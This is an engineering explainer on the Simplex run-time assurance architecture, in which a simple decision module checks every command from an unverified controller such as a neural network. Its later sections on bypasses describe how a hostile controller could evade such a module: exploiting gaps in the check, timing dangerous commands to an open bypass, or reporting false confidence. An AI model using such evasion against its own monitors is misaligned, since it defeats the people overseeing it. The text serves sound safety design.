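# Checking every command from an untrusted controller: the decision module in the Simplex architecture

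## The parts of the system and where the design came from

The Simplex architecture is a design for control systems in which a capable but unverified controller runs a machine under the supervision of a much simpler component. This component receives every command from the controller and either passes it to the machine or substitutes a command from a second, better-understood controller. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the design in the early 1990s. It now belongs to a wider practice called run-time assurance, which means keeping a system safe by checking it, and intervening, while it operates. These checks are needed because the more complex software becomes, the harder it is to verify in advance that it meets its requirements in every situation it could face. Neural networks are especially hard to verify, but much ordinary software already had this problem before they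 came into use.

### One command, from proposal to execution

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, such as an aircraft, a robot or a chemical process. The plant's state at any moment is the set of quantities that affect what it does next. For a car, these are its position, speed and heading. A digital controller works in time steps, often many per second. At each step, sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a single instruction (the command), and actuators such as motors or brakes carry it out. The plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats.

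*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) separates the plant from its environment, which is the source of disturbances that no command can control. For a car, speed and turning angle are part of the plant, while the wind and the road surface are part of the environment. Some disturbances also cannot be sensed directly. For example, a car cannot sense ice, but it can measure how much its wheels slip. Any prediction of where a command will take the plant therefore rests partly on assumptions.

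Simplex replaces the single controller of an ordinary control loop with three components. The advanced controller is the capable, unverified component that proposes commands. The baseline controller is the fallback, which may drive the plant slowly or clumsily but is simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps the plant safe. A variant described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) works with an untrusted fallback instead. The decision module sits between the two controllers and the actuators and chooses which command the plant executes. The names of the components vary widely. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where the advanced controller may be a learned one, calls the two controllers "high-performance" and "high-assurance", but the three parts and their jobs are the same.

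Crenshaw's running example is a remote-controlled car on a circular track with a wall on either side. Sensors measure the distance to each edge, and a software model uses the readings to estimate the car's state. Both controllers receive the estimate, and each computes a command. The advanced controller might propose holding speed through the bend, while the baseline controller would slow down and steer toward the middle. Both commands go to the decision module, which forwards the advanced controller's command if it passes the check and the baseline controller's command otherwise. The chosen command goes to the actuators and back to the model, which uses it to predict where the car will be next.

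On most steps, the decision module should have no noticeable effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the "desired" input that the advanced controller proposes from the "actual" input that reaches the plant. The aim is to keep the two as close as safety permits.

Decision modules differ in what they check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a test of the advanced controller's proposed action and a common shortcut that checks only the current state. With the shortcut, the module hands control to the baseline controller whenever the plant comes too near the edge of the region from which that controller can keep it safe. Designers set the margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. The shortcut is cruder because it ignores the proposed action, but the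 module still refuses the advanced controller based on where the plant could end up.

### A sorting program that is always right

The computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the inventors of Simplex, explains its logic with a sorting problem in the 2008 position paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has two programs for sorting a list. The output must be correct, and speed is desirable but not required. One program is bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbouring items until none are out of order. It is slow, but short enough to verify. The other, ComplexFastSort, is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it.

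Sha runs the two programs in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in one cannot damage the other. The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified object called "permute", which lets it rearrange the items but not modify, add or delete any. When the fast program finishes, permute goes through the list once to check whether it is in order. A timer limits how long the fast program can take, based on its expected speed. If the program produces a correct list in time, that list is the result. Otherwise, bubble sort sorts the list.

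Permute has to both restrict the fast program to rearranging the list and check that the result is in order. A check for order alone would approve an empty list, or one in which the fast program had overwritten every item with zero, because both are in order. If the program can only rearrange the items, an ordered list has to be the right answer. The design also depends on checking an answer being much faster than producing one. The check's running time grows in proportion to the length of the list (linear time), so a million items take about a million comparisons, whereas bubble sort can need some 500 billion.

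The argument does not depend on how ComplexFastSort works. Sha points out that the system is provably correct with any sorting component, including a person sorting by hand. The loss of performance is also limited, because at worst the timer runs out and bubble sort starts late. Replacing bubble sort with a faster verified program would improve this worst case.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, illustrates the benefit with a student's grades. The student is certain to get bubble sort right but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Submitting quick sort alone therefore gives the student an even chance of an A or an F, and adding a check with bubble sort in reserve raises the F to a B.

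Sha's earlier version, from a 2001 article, was simpler. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of that article, describes the fast program's output going straight into bubble sort. If the list is already in order, bubble sort finds nothing to swap and can stop after one pass, so little speed is lost. But if the list is missing items, bubble sort only orders the ones that remain, a problem that permute solves.

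### Why a physical command is harder to check

A program can test whether items are in order, but there is usually no testable definition of the right steering command. Sha notes that in physical control it may be impossible to determine whether a complex controller's command is correct, in the sense of meeting its specification. Whether steering three degrees to the left is correct depends on where the car is going and what the controller will do over the next several seconds. If the decision module could work that out, the advanced controller would be unnecessary.

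A plant also cannot start again from the original input, unlike a sorting system, which can discard a bad output and return to the list it was given, losing only time. Executing a bad command moves the plant, and the baseline controller must take over from wherever the plant is then.

Sha argues that a command of unknown correctness is safe to execute as long as one can determine that the resulting state is still within the stability margin, roughly the region where the baseline controller can still bring the plant under control. By design, the decision module always rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". It therefore accepts wasteful and pointless commands, such as those that drive a car in circles well clear of the walls.

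Checking only that the next state breaks no rule would be simpler, but it can let through a command that makes a crash unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is within the rules, but no brakes could stop it in time. Suppose a decision module checks only whether the next state is legal, a hundred times per second. In a hundredth of a second the car covers about a foot and a half. The next state, half a foot from the wall, is legal too, so the module approves whatever the advanced controller proposes, even full throttle. One step later it rejects every possible command, but too late, because full braking now ends in the wall too. Even with good brakes on a dry road, a car at that speed needs more than 300 feet to stop. The module should have refused the command that took away the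 last chance of stopping, which came long before the car was close to breaking a rule.

The constraint set contains the states that currently break no safety rule. The safe set contains only those from which a stated control law, such as "brake as hard as possible", can keep the system within the rules forever. The car by the wall is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. A command is recoverable if some way of staying safe forever still exists after it, and this is the property worth checking.

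Crenshaw states the same requirement in terms of the two controllers. Choosing the advanced controller's command now must not prevent the baseline controller from ensuring safety later. On the toy track, the baseline controller has to keep the car at least 0.5 metres from the wall, and the advanced controller may drive only while the car stays at least 0.75 metres away. The 0.25-metre difference gives the baseline controller room to act before the car reaches the 0.5-metre limit.

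### From a ball on a beam to the Boeing 777

Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues gave an early account of the design in *Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems* (1993), a progress report to the US Office of Naval Research. They observed that software failed 9.4 times as often as hardware, and that the established remedies gave no protection against whole classes of error, including mistakes in the specification. They proposed to use "simplicity" to control "complexity", and called the approach analytic redundancy. The term describes two systems that satisfy the same set of requirements but behave differently. For example, an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks can both keep passengers alive, but the masks are less comfortable.

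The team tried the idea on a ball-and-beam rig, a standard laboratory problem in which a controller tilts a beam to position a ball that rolls along it. The decision logic was very sensitive to noise, especially in the ball's velocity, which has a large and nonlinear effect on whether the ball is recoverable. The researchers added an observer, which estimates such quantities from the measurements, and the system could then operate over a much larger range of states. They also scheduled the processor so that the simple controller could take over even if the complex one crashed or entered an infinite loop. They already had a fuzzy-logic controller running and planned to try a neural network next, so unverifiable controllers of this kind were part of the plan from the start.

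By the middle of the decade the emphasis had moved to upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager did not want the change, because the last one to the control code had stopped the process completely and cost thousands of dollars. Using replicated computers that vote on each output did not solve the problem, because of what the report calls the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect, but if the majority are upgraded, a bug brings down the system. Simplex allowed a new controller to run with a dependable backup. To demonstrate this, the team balanced a rod upright on a moving cart and invited the audience to rewrite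 the control software while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the method to plasma-enhanced vapour deposition, an industrial process that chip makers use, in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), the same four researchers again presented the method as a technique for changing software safely in a running system.

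Sha made the broader case in a 2001 article, arguing partly on grounds of cost against N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote. With a fixed budget, each of three teams gets a third of the effort. Foo reports that in Sha's model, where reliability falls with complexity and rises with effort, a single well-funded version is more reliable than three voting versions nearly all the time, even on the generous assumption that the teams' mistakes are independent. This result depends on the model, which is very simple. Sha concluded that reliability comes more from a simple core that ensures the critical functions than from diversity as such.

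Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777. According to him, the airliner has a sophisticated normal controller written for it and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. To benefit from both, the aircraft should fly under the normal controller but stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope, the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

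The 777 is a good example of two controllers of unequal complexity, but not of a check on every command. Bartley, a Boeing engineer, explains in the handbook chapter *Boeing B-777* (2001) that the flight computers drop into secondary mode when enough equipment has failed, for example after a total loss of air data. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* likewise gives internal faults and missing information as the triggers, and adds that the secondary mode uses simplified computations and has no autopilot. Neither source describes a switch triggered by a dangerous command from the normal controller. The 777 does not refuse the pilot's commands either. The control wheel becomes much harder to turn as the pilot rolls the aircraft towards its bank limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past the limit.

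### When the unverified component is a person

In another of Sha's examples, a hospital patient is in effect the advanced controller. After major surgery, the patient may receive an infusion pump with a button that releases more painkiller, such as morphine, in quantities that could be lethal. The patient is issuing commands to a safety-critical device, and nobody can verify the patient as a component. The pump system as a whole must still be certifiably safe, whatever the patient does with the button. Hobbs and colleagues also include human operators among the possible sources of the commands that a run-time assurance system filters.

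Flight guidance has the same structure, except that the commands come from software instead of a patient. In Sha's example, the autopilot is certified to Level A, the most demanding level in the aircraft software standard DO-178B. The guidance system that sends it commands is too complex to be certified above Level C, but the flight control system as a whole still has to meet Level A. Engineers had been solving such problems case by case, and Sha wanted a pattern that they could verify once and then adapt to each new application.

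## Why the controller's internals are left out of the safety argument

Engineers can argue that a patient-controlled morphine pump or a flight guidance system is safe without knowing how the unverified part makes its choices. They have several reasons for leaving that part's internals out of the argument, and in some systems any one of them would be enough.

The most familiar reason is that nobody can prove the controller correct. This applies to neural networks and also to model-predictive control, which chooses each command by solving a new nonlinear optimisation problem over the next several steps. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the techniques in IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, do not handle software whose internal structure is hard to analyse. For foundation models, the large general-purpose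 models that include language models, a proof about the model alone could also miss properties that matter for safety, according to Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They note that these properties often concern how perception, planning and physical movement interact.

A proof would also cover only the version of the controller it was written for. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with an adaptive neural network, so that the pilot could fly normally even after losing some control surfaces. A network that keeps learning in flight can change its parameters between takeoff and landing. Ordinary software updates also make a proof out of date, but more slowly. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a main advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the controller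 changes.

A company that buys a controller may also have no access to its code, parameters or training data, and the supplier may change the controller without changing its interface. If the safety argument uses only the controller's commands, the company needs nothing else from the supplier to make it.

### What testing can establish

Testing also works without access to the controller's internals, but it cannot establish the low failure rates that aviation demands. Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation as one per billion flight hours.

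Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). After a clean test, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 hours can claim a rate of at most one failure per thousand hours. To claim at most one per billion hours, the tester needs about three billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take some 340,000 years to log them, and a fleet of a thousand would take 340 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours in total.

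Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test conditions match those in service and that the software stays the same, so an update restarts the count. Simulators could collect the hours faster, but the result would apply only to the simulated world, which may lack conditions its designers overlooked. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial. A decision module avoids this problem only if it is simple enough for engineers to prove it correct instead of relying on accumulated hours.

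### What "black box" means

Ladkin uses "black box" for software whose internals nobody can usefully analyse. In the Simplex literature, the term describes what a proof assumes about the software, so even a ten-line program that anyone can read is a black box if the safety proof uses only its outputs.

Let X be the set of states the plant can be in and U the set of commands it can accept. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* treats the advanced controller as a function ac that takes a state x and returns a command, ac(x) = u. The safety claim must then hold for every function from X to U, including one that always commands full throttle and one that picks the most dangerous command in each state. The proof has conditions, such as an accurate model of the plant, but none of them concerns the controller.

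The guarantee is stated for every function of the current state, and such a function always returns the same command when the same state recurs. Controllers with memory, randomness or continued learning may not, but the guarantee still covers them because the proof proceeds one step at a time. At each step the decision module holds a plan that keeps the plant safe, and it replaces that plan only with another that has passed the check. The proof does not depend on whether successive commands come from the same function, so "every function" could be replaced with "every sequence of commands". A controller that crashes and returns nothing does fall outside the definition, so the designer has to add a time limit and a default for when it expires.

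If the check is exact, it does not matter whether a faulty controller issues bad commands by accident or a malicious one chooses commands to defeat the check. The definition covers the commands of both, since "every function" includes malicious functions.

If the check has a gap, it matters a great deal whether the controller is merely faulty or designed to exploit that gap. Suppose a decision module wrongly approves dangerous commands in one small region of states, which accounts for one in a million of the dangerous commands a faulty controller would issue. If that controller issues one dangerous command an hour, it will hit the gap about once in a million hours. A controller designed to exploit the gap can steer the plant into that region with a series of acceptable commands and issue a dangerous one within hours.

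The definition also lets the controller affect the world only by returning a command. It does not cover a controller that overwrites the decision module's memory, takes up the processor time the module needs or falsifies a sensor reading. The designer has to rule these out separately, whether a faulty controller might do them by accident or a hostile one on purpose. The proof also does not cover harm that breaks none of the stated rules.

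### Proving properties of the network itself

The main alternative is to prove properties of the network itself. The user gives a verification tool a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool then either proves that every input in the range produces an output that meets the condition or finds an input that does not. The leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the output of each part of the network. If the bounds are too loose to decide either way, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again, running many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

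A standard test for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. When researchers first checked its ten properties, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The benchmarks also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its properties concerned only whether small changes to the pixels alter the label.

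Such a result about an isolated network does not show that a machine is safe. To show that, the tool must analyze the network and the plant together, because each command changes the state that the network receives next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability "the central obstacle" to doing this. They tested their own tool on 12 standard problems, each lasting between 10 and 50 time steps. The required property held in eight of them, and the tool proved it in six. None of the five tools they compared it with could prove it in the other two either, a quadrotor drone and a spacecraft docking in two dimensions.

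Zheng and colleagues are more optimistic, and hold that existing methods already work on realistic networks for control and perception. The two assessments are compatible if Zheng's applies mainly to networks in isolation, where Akinwande and colleagues agree that the tools scale well. A decision module also has to preserve safety indefinitely, and a proof over 50 steps does not cover step 51. Proofs for all future time do exist for small systems. In nine control tasks at the 2026 competition, each with two to six state variables, the tools had to prove that a plant starting inside a certified region never leaves it.

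Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, trace the difficulty to attention, a step in which the weight given to each piece of the input depends on all the others. With a tighter bound on this step, they raised the share of images they could certify against changes to the pixels from 20.3% to 77.8% for a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. With all ten digits and smaller pixel changes, the share rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only for closing quotation marks, and the proof covers a component the researchers built, not the mechanism the original model had learned.

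*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists another limit alongside scalability, the range of properties that users can express. Faster tools would not remove this limit. A driver understands "stop for pedestrians", but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

Successful verification, unlike a decision module, lets engineers learn about dangerous behaviour before the machine moves, and it may let them show that the controller will never need overriding under the conditions they examined. But the safety argument then depends on the inputs staying within the stated range, the network being unchanged since the proof, and the verification tool being right. Tool errors are a real concern. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample.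 The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Since the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, and this difference can change the verdict in borderline cases.

Ladner and colleagues say that, in the longer term, tools should output proofs that others can check. This is the same idea as Sha's sorting argument, because a small checker could then confirm the results of a large and possibly faulty verifier. The checker would still have to do this for each new version of the network.

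### Monitors that also read internal signals

A less demanding option is to keep the external check and add a monitor of the controller's internals. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues did this in *RADICS*. Their black-box monitor measures how close the system is to breaking a rule, and hands control to a safe algorithm when the system enters a "danger region". Their white-box monitor estimates how confident the AI controller is in its decisions. It affects the handover only in a "questionable region" just outside the danger region, where low confidence triggers an earlier handover and high confidence lets the AI controller keep control until the system enters the danger region.

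The researchers tested the idea on simulated traffic lights in a two-by-two grid of junctions. The safe algorithm was a fixed timer. The AI controller had trained on 500 vehicles an hour arriving on each of the eight entry roads, and under those conditions it beat the timer by around 10%. When they cut the traffic to 100 vehicles an hour on all but one of the entry roads, the AI controller did much worse.

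| Controller | Average speed in unfamiliar traffic (m/s) | Average speed over the whole run (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.90 | 5.65 |
| AI alone | 3.42 | 5.53 |
| AI with black-box monitor | 4.66 | 5.76 |
| AI with both monitors | 5.06 | 5.94 |

The second monitor helped because it detected the problem earlier. With only the black-box monitor, control also swung back and forth between the AI and the timer. But the experiment is weak evidence for reading internal signals, because the white-box monitor that Wheatman and colleagues built did not read any. Every ten seconds, it used the recent arrival rate to simulate the next 100 seconds of traffic and predict the average speed. That requires a traffic simulator and presumably a copy of the controller to run in it, but no access to the controller's internals. The test was also preliminary, with a controller that its makers describe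 as insufficiently trained.

The safety argument does not have to rely on a monitor of this kind if its signal can only bring the handover forward, because a wrong reading can then reduce performance but not safety. RADICS has this property, because the AI controller cannot keep control in the danger region, however confident it is. If high confidence could relax the outer limit, the safety of the plant would depend on the controller's estimate of itself. Wheatman and colleagues accept that the white-box monitor is not enough on its own, since it can misjudge a situation or fall behind one that changes quickly.

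They also restrict RADICS to systems in which no single decision can cause total failure, which they think probably rules out self-driving cars. A module that checks each proposed command as well as the state could reject a command that would cause such a failure.

### How much confidence the controller still needs

Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance should increase confidence in safety but does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller. In the same article, they also write that an assured mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whichever controller the designer chooses. If that is true, it is not obvious why any confidence in the controller is still needed.

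Zheng and colleagues argue that a Simplex design lets powerful models contribute without making the models' correctness "a prerequisite for every system-level safety claim". They add that models that write programs or specifications can even stay outside the trusted computing base (the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) if a small, trustworthy checker validates their output. However, a steering command usually can't be judged right or wrong against a specification, as a program or a sorted list can. For physical systems, they also propose testing how the controller fails and using the results to decide when the monitor should step in, so they do not ignore the controller entirely.

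Ladkin calls an adaptive controller one of the main influences on a system's safety and expects it to be accurate on every input it could receive in service. He is discussing a controller whose commands go straight to the actuators, so this does not contradict the black-box approach. He adds that any protection against the controller's mistakes has to sit between it and the actuators, which is where Simplex puts the decision module.

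Much of the disagreement disappears once the guarantee is read as a conditional. If the plant model, the sensors and the check are all as the proof assumes, confidence in the controller adds nothing to safety. In practice engineers are never certain of those assumptions, so the controller's quality does matter. If the controller issues r dangerous commands an hour and the module wrongly lets through a fraction q of them, dangerous commands reach the plant at a rate of r × q an hour. With one dangerous command an hour, meeting the aviation target requires q to be no more than one in a billion. With at most one per thousand hours, q can be as high as one in a million. Testing can establish that lower rate in about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command.

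This favours Hobbs and colleagues, but the multiplication is valid only if the controller's mistakes and the module's mistakes are independent. A single bad sensor can cause both, by misleading the controller into a dangerous command and the module into approving it. The calculation fails altogether against a controller that works to defeat the check, because it would choose commands that the module misjudges, and it could behave perfectly for 3,000 hours of testing first. A good record therefore gives some assurance against accidents but very little against an adversary, so the safety argument against an adversary has to rest on the decision module and its assumptions.

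## Making sure no command bypasses the decision module

A decision module can only refuse commands that reach it. If the advanced controller has another route to the motors, such as a shared data bus or a maintenance port, even a perfect check cannot stop commands sent that way. The guarantee therefore depends on both the check and how engineers wire the system, divide its memory and schedule its processor.

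### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers worked out the requirements for such a component in the 1970s, for a different purpose. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to read files above their clearance. The operating system was supposed to prevent this, but it contained 100,000 or more instructions and usually ran with memory protection suspended, so a mistake almost anywhere in it could give an attacker access. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

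Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, even for the operating system's own actions, and to be small enough for analysis and testing to show that it is correct. The same requirements apply to a decision module, but the last is harder to meet because the module has to predict what state a command will put the plant in, rather than look up a permission.

Checking every access is usually called complete mediation, one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their original list, which Levchenko reprints in *Principles* (2017) for a computer security course, extends the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For example, if a robot arm's motors accept direct commands in maintenance mode and the advanced controller can switch that mode on, the controller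 can bypass the decision module.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise being sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A user's permissions on a shared computer may have changed since that check. The state of the plant in a control system also changes, so a command that was safe one step ago may not be safe now. They add that normal use does not reveal an unwanted path, because normal users do not try to take it. Finding one requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware.

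Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive" in general computing, while other principles from the 1975 list have become standard practice. A decision module has an easier task in one respect, since it guards a few actuators instead of every file and device on a shared computer.

### What a bypass costs

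In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume in their safety proof that no command bypasses the module. At each step, the plant executes the controller's proposal if the module has certified it and switches to the fallback otherwise, and the controller has no other channel to the actuator. If the check is sound and the fallback is certified, their limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule is the same for every controller, even a hostile one swapped in during a run.

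If the controller can write directly to the actuator with probability p, the violation rate is at least p times its rate of dangerous commands. This follows from the calculation for an imperfect check, in which the controller issues r dangerous commands an hour and the module wrongly approves a fraction q of them. If a share p of commands also goes around the module, dangerous commands reach the plant at an hourly rate of

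r × [p + (1 − p)q] ≥ r × p.

A better check lowers q, but the total cannot fall below r × p. If the controller issues one dangerous command an hour and p is one in a million, a dangerous command still bypasses even a perfect check once every million hours on average, which is a thousand times the aviation limit.

This bounds violations only if "dangerous" means that no way of staying safe remains after the command. Wan and colleagues use a looser category that includes commands that merely lack a safety certificate, and they acknowledge that such commands do not always break a rule.

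The multiplication also assumes that the bypass opens at random moments. A hostile controller that can tell when the bypass is open will save its dangerous commands for those moments. At a hundred commands a second, a bypass that opens for one command in a million will open about every three hours. If the bypass is permanently open, the controller can use it at any time.

Attackers have used routes that would bypass a decision module. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how a former employee in Australia used stolen radio equipment to send commands to sewage facilities, while the alarms failed to reach the central computer. A check on that computer's commands would have missed the radio commands. The paper also describes researchers who exploited weaknesses in a car's internal network to disable its brakes and stop its engine, whatever the driver did. A check inside one unit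 does not protect an actuator that accepts messages from any unit on the network.

A rule in the module's own software can also create a bypass, for example if the designers save computing time by skipping the check whenever the controller reports high confidence in its command. Wan and colleagues point out that a hostile controller can report maximum confidence every time, so that the module checks nothing. The rule is risky even if the controller isn't hostile. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) note in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that small malicious changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong output with very high confidence. If a fraction c of the dangerous commands come with high confidence, at least r × c of them reach the plant each hour, regardless of how often the controller is both confident and right.

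The module may still use information from the controller, as long as the guarantee holds whatever the controller reports. For example, it can work out which commands are safe and keep only those the controller also suggested, because this can only remove commands from the safe set. The same condition applies to shortcuts such as skipping the check after a long run of approved commands or giving a language model standing permission to use a software tool.

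### One cycle and its deadlines

Nesti and colleagues, at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and the software company Accelerat, measured how long each part of a control cycle takes. They used a rotary pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The motor needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In each cycle, the trusted software reads two angle sensors and sends the state to a neural network, which runs under Linux on other cores of the same chip. The trusted software then reads the network's proposed command and sends the motor either that command or the baseline controller's. A safety monitor, which runs every 2 milliseconds and takes priority over the other trusted tasks, selects which controller to use.

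| Step | Shortest time (µs) | Longest time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Send the state to the network | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Read the network's proposal | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Calculate how close the state is to instability | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Choose the controller | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Full round trip through the neural network | 289 | 3,976 |

The longest measured times for the trusted steps add up to about 13 microseconds, or 0.3% of the cycle. The round trip through the network was far less predictable, and the slowest one finished only 24 microseconds before the deadline. These figures come from 10,000 samples, the number of cycles in just 40 seconds, so in longer use some proposals may well arrive late.

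If the controller is late, silent or has crashed, the deadline arrives without a new proposal, and the module can release the baseline controller's command whatever the cause. This requires a way to tell whether a proposal is new. In the Sant'Anna design, proposals arrive in a memory slot that holds a single message. When the network crashes, its last command stays in the slot, and a module that only read the slot would keep sending that command to the motor. The safety monitor therefore also checks that the message is fresh.

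A proposal that misses its deadline and arrives in the next cycle does not by itself threaten safety. The guarantee covers any command the controller could issue, even one based on outdated information, provided the module checks the command against the plant's current state. The module also has to copy each proposal into its own memory before checking it, because a hostile controller could otherwise replace the command between approval and release.

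Mohan and colleagues also treat unusual timing as a sign of intrusion. Once it settled, their controller, which balanced a rod on a moving cart, took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles per run, a range of 0.6 microseconds. It sent messages at the start and end of each run and while the processor was idle. A separate chip handed control to the baseline controller if a message came too early, too late or out of order. To make the timing this regular, the researchers disabled interrupts while the controller ran and switched off a neighbouring processor core. The round trip in the Sant'Anna experiment varied by about 3,700 microseconds, so the method suits small, predictable controllers much better than neural networks under Linux. An attacker who reproduces the expected timing can evade this check, but the check on the plant's physical state still applies.

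The check can also overrun. The actuator still needs a command at the deadline, but releasing the unchecked proposal would bypass the module and give a hostile controller a reason to look for commands that take a long time to check. The module can instead follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it has a reason to grant it. It prepares the baseline command before the check begins and replaces it only if the check approves the proposal in time. A timer that the check cannot delay then releases whichever command is in place. Falling back to the baseline command is safe if the previous check established that the baseline controller could take over from the plant's current state. Some designs store an escape plan instead, and Hobbs and colleagues note that such a system can revert at any time to its most recently computed safe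 trajectory.

Designers can also choose a check whose running time is short and fixed. The pendulum's stability calculation needs only about 20 multiplications. Calculating every state the plant might reach is more thorough, but Nesti and colleagues warn that it can take too much memory and processing time for a real-time system.

### Isolating the controller

Many early Simplex systems ran both controllers and the decision module on one processor under one operating system. As *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) points out, this design protects only against faults in the advanced controller's own logic. If the operating system crashes, the decision module stops too.

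*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) presents a version of Simplex that also survives faults in the operating system and the processor. This version moves the decision module and the baseline controller to dedicated hardware, typically an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The researchers deliberately introduced faults in the controller and operating system while the system balanced a pendulum, and they also applied the design to a heart pacemaker. In an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), Bak used model checking, an automated search through a design's possible states, to help verify the decision logic before generating the hardware code. This approach comes close to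 meeting Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify.

Separate hardware helps only if the actuator wires lead to it. The pendulum that Mohan and colleagues bought was set up for an ordinary computer to read its sensors and drive its motor. They rerouted both through a small microcontroller attached to the FPGA, so that the main computer could only read sensor values from the FPGA's memory and write proposed commands there. The microcontroller became part of the trusted computing base, because a fault in it could change a command after the decision module had checked it.

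The sensor wires matter just as much. The Stuxnet worm took over industrial controllers and drove motors at up to 1,604 Hz, when their normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed everything working correctly. A decision module that received its readings through an infected controller could also get false readings.

With separate hardware, engineers can also restart the advanced controller's computer while the decision module keeps the plant safe. But switching to backup hardware takes time. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes an FPGA prototype with a 4-millisecond cycle that detects a failed unit, starts a fallback on its partner and restores the stored state within 5 milliseconds. The plant can miss a command in that time, so the safety margin has to allow for the delay.

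A second computer adds weight and uses power, which may be too much for small robots and drones. The alternative is to divide one chip into compartments. A separation kernel is a small program that gives each compartment its own memory and devices and controls all communication between them. A hypervisor does similar work but lets each compartment run a complete operating system. Nesti and colleagues cite earlier projects that separated trusted from untrusted software, using the seL4 kernel in drones and a system called PikeOS in spacecraft.

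Compartments on one chip still share some hardware. A busy controller can slow the decision module by filling a shared cache or using up memory bandwidth, without accessing the module's data. CLARE, the hypervisor in the Sant'Anna design, therefore divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each compartment. The hypervisor and the chip are part of the trusted computing base, and a chip failure can stop both the controller and the decision module.

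### Neural networks behind a hypervisor

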